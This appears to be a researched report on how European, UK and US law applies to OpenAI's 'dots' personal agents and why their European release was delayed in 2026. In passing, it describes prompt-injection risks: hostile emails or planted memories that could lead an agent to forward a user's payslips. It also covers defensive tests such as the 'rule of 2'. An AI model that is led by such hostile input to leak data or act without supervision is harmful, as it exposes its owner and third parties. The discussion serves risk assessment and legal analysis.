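Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An AI agent that chooses which flats to show its owner doesn't normally make such a decision. An AI agent that rejects her rental application for a letting agency without human involvement probably does, because she loses the chance of a home. She could then explain her side, contest the result and ask for a person to review it. The same rule applies to an employer whose agent filters job applications.

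A controller must carry out a *data protection impact assessment*, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them, before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. In the AEPD's view, whether using an agent requires one depends on the type of agent and what the organisation does with it. The case for an assessment is clear for a provider whose agents read very many people's mailboxes, since the GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of sensitive data.

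The AEPD also suggests a minimum security test for agents, the "rule of 2". Without human supervision, an agent shouldn't combine all three of uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and automatic action. This resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the AEPD counts changing the agent's long-term memory as an automatic action. An idle dot that reads email and saves notes from it would fail the test even if it can't send a message. If dots do save notes this way, storing unreviewed notes separately would be a legal safeguard as well as a technical one.

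### What the AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that can operate with varying levels of autonomy and may adapt after deployment. A dot fits that definition, but the Act has no category for agents that keep memory or a computer between sessions. The duties it imposes depend mainly on what a system is for and which model it uses.

Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If a dot exchanges messages with a landlord on its own, he should be told. If the user reads and approves each email before it goes out under her name, it is less clear that the landlord is dealing directly with the AI. A short disclosure at the end of the email would remove the doubt. Article 50 also requires machine-readable marks on generated text, images and sound, with an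 exception for ordinary editing help.

Companies that supply a general-purpose model, such as GPT-6 Astra, have separate duties to document the model, give information to developers who build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. They must test the models, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties matter for agents because an agent's resistance to hostile instructions depends partly on its model. But evaluating the model alone won't reveal a shared folder or a poisoned memory in one user's dot.

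The strictest rules cover *high-risk* uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. A personal assistant doesn't become high-risk just because someone could misuse it for one of these uses. But an employer that sets up a general agent to rank job applicants can take on the duties of a provider, because it has changed the system's intended purpose.

In July 2026 an amendment known as the Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

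| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI; the Commission's powers to enforce the duties on models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on high-risk uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys |

An employer that starts using an agent to screen applicants in December 2026 has about a year before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, but must already follow the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

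### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, based on a declared 159.1 million users, according to its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* calls it the first generative AI service to come under these rules.

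The Commission's press release, reproduced in EACCNY's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI four months from notification to meet the extra duties, "i.e. by January 2027". PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December. The exact day depends on when the Commission notified the company, but anything OpenAI launched in autumn 2026 came out before the extra duties applied.

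Article 34 will require OpenAI to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before it deploys features "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, such as the protection of personal data. A feature that lets an agent read millions of mailboxes unprompted could well qualify, although the Act doesn't define "critical impact". OpenAI would be the first to judge whether a new feature qualifies.

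It is also unsettled whether dots are part of the designated service. The Commission has not yet published its decision, but it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. But Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems", and they think there is a case that ChatGPT's chat function is one. A similar case could be made for a dot that searches the web for flats and shares memories with ChatGPT. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a dot that only sorts invoices falls outside the designated service, because its work is further from search.

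The classification also affects adverts. The DSA bans adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, which would rule out showing pram adverts to the woman in Dublin because software had guessed at fertility treatment. According to PPC Land, the EU's data protection authorities confirm in guidelines that the ban applies even where the GDPR would allow an exception. PPC Land treats the ban as relevant to ChatGPT, but the DSA applies it to "online platforms", and the Commission designated ChatGPT only as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT should count as a mixture of both. If regulators agreed, the ban would apply much more clearly. For now, according to PPC Land, OpenAI chooses adverts in Europe by the topic of the conversation, general location and type of device.

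Enforcement is slow. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. A company that launches an agent without assessing its risks could therefore operate it for a long time before being fined, though the size of the fine gives it a reason to do the assessment.

### Combining data under the Digital Markets Act

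The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to *gatekeepers*, companies such as Meta and Google that control major routes between businesses and consumers. Article 5(2) prohibits them from combining personal data from a designated service, such as Instagram or Google Search, with data from their other services unless they give the user a specific choice and the user consents. They must still offer users who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version.

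This rule affects agents that learn about their users. If Meta wanted Muse to suggest restaurants based on somebody's Instagram activity, a general acceptance of terms wouldn't be enough. Meta would have to ask specifically about combining Instagram data with Muse, and offer a version of Muse that works without it. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the same rule for making users choose between paying for Facebook and Instagram and accepting personalised adverts.

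The rule would also apply if Google's Gemini Spark combined a user's search history with her email. OpenAI isn't a gatekeeper, so the DMA doesn't restrict how it combines a dot's memories with ChatGPT's, although the GDPR does. Vermeulen and Lemoine think designating OpenAI as a gatekeeper is no longer far-fetched, because the DMA covers search engines, but they point out that the company would have to meet a more demanding test.

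### Does an agent need approval before launch?

None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a general personal agent before it goes on sale. They contain several weaker steps, which companies and journalists can easily mistake for approval.

| Step | When it applies | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment (AI Act) | Before a high-risk system goes on the market, once those duties apply | For most high-risk uses the provider checks its own system; some need an outside body |
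| Prior consultation (GDPR, Article 36) | When a company's own assessment finds a high risk that it can't sufficiently reduce | Give written advice within 8 weeks, or 14 in complex cases, and if necessary ban the processing |
| Impact or risk assessment (GDPR, Article 35; DSA, Article 34) | Before high-risk processing, or before a feature with critical impact | Ask to see the assessment and penalise a poor or missing one |
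| Notification (AI Act, Article 52) | Within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk | Classify and supervise the model |
| Informal talks | Whenever both sides want them | Ask questions and warn that it may use its powers |

Prior consultation comes closest to approval, but a company that believes it has reduced the risk enough doesn't have to consult the authority. Informal talks have no legal deadline and end without a licence, but a provider may still prefer to wait for an answer, because the authority can order it to stop once it has launched. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, four months after its launch, and OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about a month.

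A company that delays releasing an agent in Europe may therefore have sound legal reasons, such as an unfinished assessment or doubts about Article 9, but describing these as "waiting for approval" would be misleading.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. An injured person must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, which would make an AI agent's logs very important.

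People may dispute whether the Directive covers dots, because they first appeared in September 2026, before the new rules applied. But the Directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change is a software update, so it could cover a dot that gains major new powers in 2027.

The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. If a defective dot wiped the family photographs from a laptop it could access, the owner could claim. She probably couldn't claim for money she paid to a fake travel firm on the dot's advice, because the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. It also doesn't cover privacy violations as such, so for the payslips in the shared folder she would need to use the GDPR. That allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss if she can prove a breach, actual damage and a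 link between them.

If a hostile email causes harm and a defect in the agent contributed, the provider can't reduce its liability to the victim by blaming the attacker. Whether vulnerability to prompt injection is a defect is an open question. A court would ask what safety the public is entitled to expect. OpenAI could truthfully argue that no company can fully prevent these attacks, but a dot that forwarded payslips in response to a crude and well-known trick would still be hard to defend.

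#### Warnings to users

Companies warn users that agents make mistakes and ask users to supervise them. Such a warning can reduce a company's liability somewhat. It affects the level of safety that people expect, and a court may reduce compensation if the user was also at fault, for instance by turning off an approval that would have prevented the loss. But according to the Directive's recitals, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A company also can't exclude this liability in its terms of service.

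Data protection regulators take a similar view. The AEPD describes a temptation to blame the human supervisor for a failure rather than the design that allowed it, and insists that supervision can't replace the controller's own care. The ICO says organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems. The evidence from Codex supports both regulators. If OpenAI's own staff approve commands they haven't properly considered, a provider can foresee that its customers will too, and should design for it.

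### The UK, Switzerland and the United States

The user in Leeds has much the same data protection rights as the woman in Dublin, because the UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since made it easier for companies to automate decisions. It requires safeguards and sets stricter limits on decisions that involve sensitive data. The ICO is updating its guidance on automated decisions, and its *AI'll get that* (2026) says the regulator will monitor agents and work with developers throughout 2026.

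The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Online Safety Act requires search engines and social platforms to assess risks before making significant changes, but focuses on illegal content and harm to children. The EU's new liability rules don't protect the user in Leeds, so she would have to rely on contract, negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which doesn't clearly cover software supplied on its own.

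Data and platform laws vary within Europe. Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the EEA. Its data protection act resembles the GDPR, but private companies don't generally need a legal basis for each use of data as long as they follow the act's principles. Fines of up to 250,000 francs fall mainly on responsible individuals. In Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, the GDPR applies as part of the EEA agreement, but according to PPC Land the Digital Services Act does not yet apply.

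The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including a company's failure to delete data it promised to delete. Most other protection comes from the states. California requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, but again they don't need approval. California also lets residents ask companies to delete personal data, but only data the company collected from the person making the request. If OpenAI obtained details of a Los Angeles landlord's divorce from a tenant's mailbox, the landlord might have no right to have them erased.

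## Release by country, account type and feature

OpenAI began offering dots to Pro subscribers in most countries on 29 September 2026, but not in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (EEA), which is made up of the EU states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The user in Leeds therefore couldn't have started her flat search with a dot on a personal account before 2 December. If her employer had paid for a ChatGPT Business Premium seat, she could have used one in Leeds that autumn.

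This is a *staged rollout*, in which a company releases a product to some countries, account types or features first and to others later.

### The gates

A dot is available only to people whose accounts meet all of OpenAI's conditions, including those on country and subscription. OpenAI also requires owners of personal dots to be at least 18.

Individual features have their own restrictions. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay for things, works only in the United States. Only some Pro subscribers in the United States, Canada and Mexico can text a dot, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI розширила доступ до Dots*. A Plus subscriber in Dublin can therefore have a dot look for a washing machine, but it can't pay for one through ChatGPT Wallet or text her about what it finds.

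Holding back a feature doesn't always make users safer. If a dot in Ireland can pay with a card saved on a shop's website but not with Wallet, its purchases lack Wallet's extra protections.

Default settings determine which features people get if they never change them. When OpenAI brought memories to Codex, its programming agent, in Europe, it left them off until the user turned them on. In a company's workspace, the administrator can turn a feature on or off under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule, but if the administrator does nothing, employees get the feature only under the opt-out rule.

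The least obvious restriction on availability depends on the location of the data. *Data residency* means that a provider stores a customer's data in a chosen region, and *inference residency* means that it also runs the model there. OpenAI doesn't offer dots to workspaces that use either kind of residency in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

The reason may be technical. According to OpenAI's *Data residency for ChatGPT*, GPT-5.2 is the only model available in ChatGPT with UAE inference residency, and ChatGPT Work and the improved version of memory are unavailable there. Dots run on newer models and hand some of their tasks to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) say that the UAE restriction on one of those newer models, GPT-6.1 Terra, depends on where inference runs, not on where the user is. An employee in London could therefore be without a dot because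 her company's inference runs in the UAE, while someone in Dubai could use one if their company's inference runs elsewhere.

### Dots from September to December

At launch on 29 September, consumers needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, to use dots. Engadget reported that OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK, but offered dots to Business Premium customers in every region where it sells ChatGPT. Enterprise, education and healthcare customers could try dots if an administrator agreed.

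On 19 November OpenAI began testing dots with a small group of Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. On 2 December it opened dots to Plus subscribers generally, and to personal accounts in the European countries it had excluded.

| Account or feature | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro in the EEA, UK and Switzerland | Not available | Available |
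| Pro in other supported countries | Available, arriving over several days | Available |
| Plus | Not available in any country | Available in supported countries |
| Business | Premium seats | Premium and Standard seats |
| Enterprise, education and healthcare | Off until an administrator turns dots on | On unless an administrator opts out |
| Texting | Planned | Some Pro subscribers in three countries |
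| ChatGPT Wallet | Not yet launched | Plus and Pro in the United States |

The regional exclusion mainly affected people in Europe who already paid at least $100 a month, delaying their access by 64 days. It made almost no difference to a Plus subscriber in Leeds, because a Plus subscriber in Chicago also had to wait until December unless OpenAI had picked her for the test.

#### When the business default changed

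Accounts of the business release variously date a change to 18 November, 2 December or 14 January. According to OpenAI's help page, the default setting changed on 18 November. Until then, members of an eligible workspace could use dots only if the administrator had enabled them. From that day, dots were available unless the administrator opted out. OpenAI described this default in its public announcement two weeks later, on 2 December.

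The January date is when billing for Enterprise dots begins. Digital Matters' *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026) compared the 16 and 19 November versions of the help page. In the first, billing was due to begin on 18 November, the same day as the new default. By the second, OpenAI had moved billing to 14 January 2027 but had not changed the date of the default. Even before billing for dots begins, OpenAI charges for work that a dot hands to ChatGPT Work or Codex.

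Although dots were on by default from 18 November, Digital Matters notes that each member has to create her own. If the administrator has missed the notice, an employee can do this without asking anyone, and no invoice will draw attention to it during the eight-week free period. By then her dot may have memories, connected apps and scheduled tasks, which the company would have to sort out if it decided against dots. An administrator who is unsure would do better to opt out first and then admit a small group.

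### Operator, Codex and Muse

OpenAI had released agents in stages before. It launched Operator, its browser agent, in the United States in January 2025. In February it extended access to Pro subscribers in Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and some other countries, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s ‘Operator’ AI Agent Starts Rollout In Select Countries* (2025). OpenAI said it was still working on making Operator available in the EU, Switzerland, Norway, Liechtenstein and Iceland. Pro subscribers aged 18 or over in those countries got access in March, heise online's *OpenAI brings the operator to Germany* reported.

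OpenAI launched deep research in early February 2025, and Pro subscribers in the UK, Switzerland and the EEA could use it by 5 February, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025). The wait was longer for Operator, which could fill in forms and work in a website the user had signed in to, whereas deep research at that time searched the web and wrote a report. Two products are too few to establish that those with more power to act generally take longer to arrive.

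In 2026 OpenAI limited several Codex features by region or subscription. On 29 May it released "computer use", which lets Codex see, click and type in a user's own programs, on Windows, but not in the EEA, the UK or Switzerland. In June it made computer use available in those regions on both Mac and Windows, along with a Chrome extension and memories. *Now in Europe*, a post on OpenAI's community forum that reproduces the change list, lists memories as "off by default" there. OpenAI offered Chronicle, which builds memories from what is on the screen, only as an opt-in preview for Pro subscribers.

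OpenAI's advertising isn't an agent feature, but its release offers another comparison. It began with a pilot in the United States in February 2026, reached the UK in June and expanded to 31 other European markets on 24 August, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*.

| Product | First release | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, for Pro | January 2025 | February 2025 | March 2025 |
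| Deep research, for Pro | Early February 2025 | 5 February 2025 | 5 February 2025 |
| ChatGPT advertising | February 2026 | June 2026 | August 2026 |
| Codex computer use on Windows | 29 May 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Dots, for Pro | 29 September 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

When OpenAI releases a product, it sometimes groups the UK with the EU and sometimes with the rest of the world.

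Other companies started with only the United States, where Meta launched Muse and Anthropic opened Claude Duet to a waiting list. These launches excluded Canada and Australia as well as Europe, so European law can't fully explain them.

### Why European personal accounts waited

OpenAI gave no reason for the exclusion when it launched dots or in its December announcement. A later press report attributed the wait to regulatory approvals, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention any, and none of the European laws described earlier requires approval for a general personal agent. OpenAI may have talked informally with regulators, but it has not said so. The cause therefore has to be inferred from which accounts OpenAI excluded.

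#### The AI Act and the Digital Services Act

The EU's AI Act is an obvious explanation for the delay, but a poor one. It doesn't apply to OpenAI's customers in the UK or Switzerland, who waited just as long. It also doesn't explain why Business Premium customers in Paris could have a dot in September. Their dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, as those in the US did, and OpenAI's duties for that model didn't depend on the type of seat.

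The Digital Services Act has a similar problem. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Act four weeks before the launch of dots, and OpenAI told PYMNTS (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, 2026) that it was preparing to meet the additional requirements. But the Act doesn't apply in the UK or Switzerland, and OpenAI released dots in the EU before those requirements took effect.

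#### Data protection

Data protection law could explain why the release varies by both country and account type. All the excluded countries apply the GDPR or a similar law. OpenAI is the controller for personal accounts, but in a company's workspace most of a controller's duties fall to the employer. Business customers also get a contract that sets out each party's role under the GDPR, according to OpenAI's *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide*. OpenAI could therefore have had more legal work to finish before offering dots to a freelancer in Dublin than to a company there.

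That explanation is an inference, and OpenAI's earlier releases count against it. The *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes show that in May OpenAI excluded European business users from computer use on Windows. In June it also excluded them from Record & Replay, a feature that turns a demonstrated task into a reusable skill. If business contracts remove the main legal obstacle, these users should have had access from the start.

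One possible explanation is that both features work on the employee's own computer, where they can see whatever is on her screen. A dot, by contrast, works on a separate cloud computer and can't access its owner's laptop until she allows it. Computer History, which records activity on a Mac, also fits this pattern. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of the release notes, European business users got it only in a later stage, in August 2026, and an administrator had to enable it first. But this explanation was made to fit a handful of cases, and a new case could easily contradict it.

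British subscribers got Operator a few weeks before German ones, even though the UK had essentially the same data protection law as the EU in February 2025. Brazil, whose data protection law resembles the GDPR, was also in the earlier group. The text of the law therefore can't be the only factor in release timing. OpenAI may have expected the authorities to enforce the law differently, or may have finished some countries' paperwork first.

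#### Capacity, language and payments

Dots were expensive to run. Engadget described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's most powerful and most expensive model, and OpenAI warned that eligible accounts might not get access for several days. A shortage of computing capacity would explain why OpenAI began with subscribers who paid at least $100 a month.

Capacity could also help to explain the regional exclusion. OpenAI said in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* (July 2025) that EU countries were among its top markets for subscribers, so leaving them out would have reduced demand considerably. Plus subscribers and Europeans later got access on the same day, after OpenAI had widened the range of models that dots can use. If the law alone had kept Europeans out, there would be no particular reason for the dates to match, though a company may save up changes for one large announcement. Capacity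 doesn't explain why OpenAI excluded precisely the countries with GDPR-like laws but still served Business Premium customers in them.

Language is a weak explanation for the country limits on dots, since British subscribers speak English and Son Mühür's *ChatGPT Dots nedir, nasıl kullanılır, ne zaman erişime açılacak* reported that Turkey was not among the restricted countries at launch. Payments explain these limits much less well than they explain the limits on Wallet, which OpenAI built with American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa. Wallet didn't exist in September, and Europeans got dots in December without it.

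Commercial pressure could have influenced the release schedule without determining which countries were included. Meta had announced Muse three weeks before OpenAI's developer conference. A company that wants to show its agent on a fixed date has a reason to launch where it is ready and leave harder cases for later, but commercial pressure also gives it a reason not to keep good customers waiting for long.

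Unfinished data protection work on personal accounts best explains whom OpenAI excluded in September. Limited capacity is a plausible explanation for when it let them in. Either conclusion could change if OpenAI published its risk assessment or explained its decision.

### What a delay can do for safety

The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just launched Dots* argued that a cautious rollout made sense because an agent with access to apps and a browser can do more damage than a chatbot that gives a bad answer. Releasing to a smaller group first limits how many people a fault can hurt before the provider finds it.

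Suppose a fault harms one owner in 100,000 each week. All the numbers here are invented. If 20,000 people use the agent for nine weeks, that makes 180,000 weeks of use, and the chance that the fault appears at least once is

1 − 0.99999¹⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 83%

On average, the fault harms about two people in that time. If the provider had started with two million users, the same fault would have harmed about 20 in the first week. Staging is worthwhile here, provided that somebody notices and reports the harm. But a fault a hundred times rarer would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in the first group.

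These figures understate how hard slow faults are to catch. A planted memory may do nothing for months, and the payslips in the shared Drive folder were discovered only because a friend mentioned them. Such faults may go unnoticed in nine weeks of use. The first users may also differ from later ones, since somebody who pays $100 a month for an agent is probably more experienced with AI than the average Plus subscriber. Criminals also have less reason to write hostile adverts for dots while few people own one.

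The first users bear the risk of this testing. If the exclusion protected anyone in Leeds, it did so partly because faults appeared first among paying subscribers in places such as Chicago and Istanbul. OpenAI would treat these subscribers more fairly if it told them which protections were unfinished and promised to compensate them for any losses caused by a fault in the early version.

The regional restriction also protects only account holders. OpenAI excluded personal accounts in Ireland, but customers elsewhere could still give their dots access to messages from Irish people. For example, if an American planning to move to Dublin had given her dot access to her email in October, it could have read an Irish landlord's message about his divorce.

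#### What improved before December

Europeans who got a dot in December received a somewhat better product than Americans had bought in September. OpenAI had continued to test its safety protections and said it had used the results to strengthen them. It announced the activity view and smoother sign-ins with saved passwords. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026) reported that OpenAI also introduced a Privacy Center, where users can review what the dot may access and do.

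Owners still couldn't delete an individual memory, which was one of the clearest conflicts between the product and the right to erasure. If data protection work caused the wait, it didn't resolve that conflict.

OpenAI offered these improvements to everyone, so it might have made them all even if it had admitted Europeans in September. There is no group of otherwise similar countries where it released dots without a delay and recorded the harm separately. Without such a comparison, the release dates can't show that the European delay prevented any accidents.

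dpa-AFX (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers when OpenAI opened dots to Plus. The company went from a brief test with a small group of these subscribers to a general release in 13 days. Even with a gradual rollout, that is little time to learn how less experienced owners use the product. OpenAI would learn more by raising access from 1% of Plus subscribers to 5% and then 20%, with a pause at each level, than by adding a region and a plan at the same time.

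Withholding a risky feature can do more for safety than withholding the whole agent. The AI Agent Index records that OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory in 2025. Customers could still use the rest of the product.

### The case against regulation

In a July 2025 post, OpenAI urged the EU to assess how "regulatory settings might affect the pace of AI adoption" and the availability of the technology. It wanted simpler rules, especially for start-ups, but also said it intended to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

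If data protection law did cause the wait for dots, critics have a strong argument in this case. A freelancer in Dublin paid for the same Pro plan as one in Chicago but had no dot to notice an article she hadn't billed for, while her larger competitor could get one through its Business Premium seats. The rules would then have favoured the company with an administrator and a contract over the person working alone, who had the most to gain from an assistant. When she received a dot after 64 days, she still couldn't delete its individual memories, so the delay would not have given her the control that might have justified it.

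Uncertainty can make this worse. Because no licence settles the matter in advance, a cautious company may delay releasing an agent that would have been lawful. Small developers are likely to find this uncertainty harder to handle than OpenAI does, since they have fewer lawyers and would be hurt more by losing a market.

Digiday also attributes the slower European launch of advertising to the GDPR, which requires explicit consent to personalised targeting unless a company can justify another basis. This is reasonable evidence that consent rules can slow a release, though the six months spent building an advertising business from nothing must account for some of the time.

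### The case for regulation

The best evidence for regulation is its effect on people who never change a setting. OpenAI turned Codex memories off by default in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland, so a programmer in Dublin who installs Codex and ignores its menus gets no memories. By naming these regions, OpenAI implied that the default differs elsewhere. A programmer who wants Codex to remember her preferences can turn memories on in a minute, while the rule protects a colleague who doesn't know the feature exists.

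Advertising shows the same effect. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reported that, under OpenAI's European policy, users of the Free and Go plans get personalised adverts, based on past chats and memory, only if they consent. The link to the GDPR is fairly direct here, because the policy names consent as the legal basis. The policy doesn't cover dots, which neither plan includes.

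Supporters of regulation can give it too much credit for protective defaults, however. Computer History is off by default for business users in Europe, but Notebookcheck reports that it is generally shipped switched off and that each user has to opt in. OpenAI had good reason to make a tool that logs clicks and typing optional whatever the law required, especially since such tools attract criticism. OpenAI released the Privacy Center on the day dots reached European consumers, so a legal motive is plausible, but it also gave the Privacy Center to customers elsewhere and didn't attribute it to any law.

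The Codex default is therefore better evidence of a benefit than the two-month wait for dots, because it changed what the software did for particular people. It also suggests that OpenAI could have let European Pro subscribers use dots in September with background reading of email switched off, and asked them to turn it on once they had seen what the dot would read and keep. Such a dot would have missed the forgotten invoice unless its owner had opted in, but it could still have searched for flats every weekday and asked before writing to a landlord.
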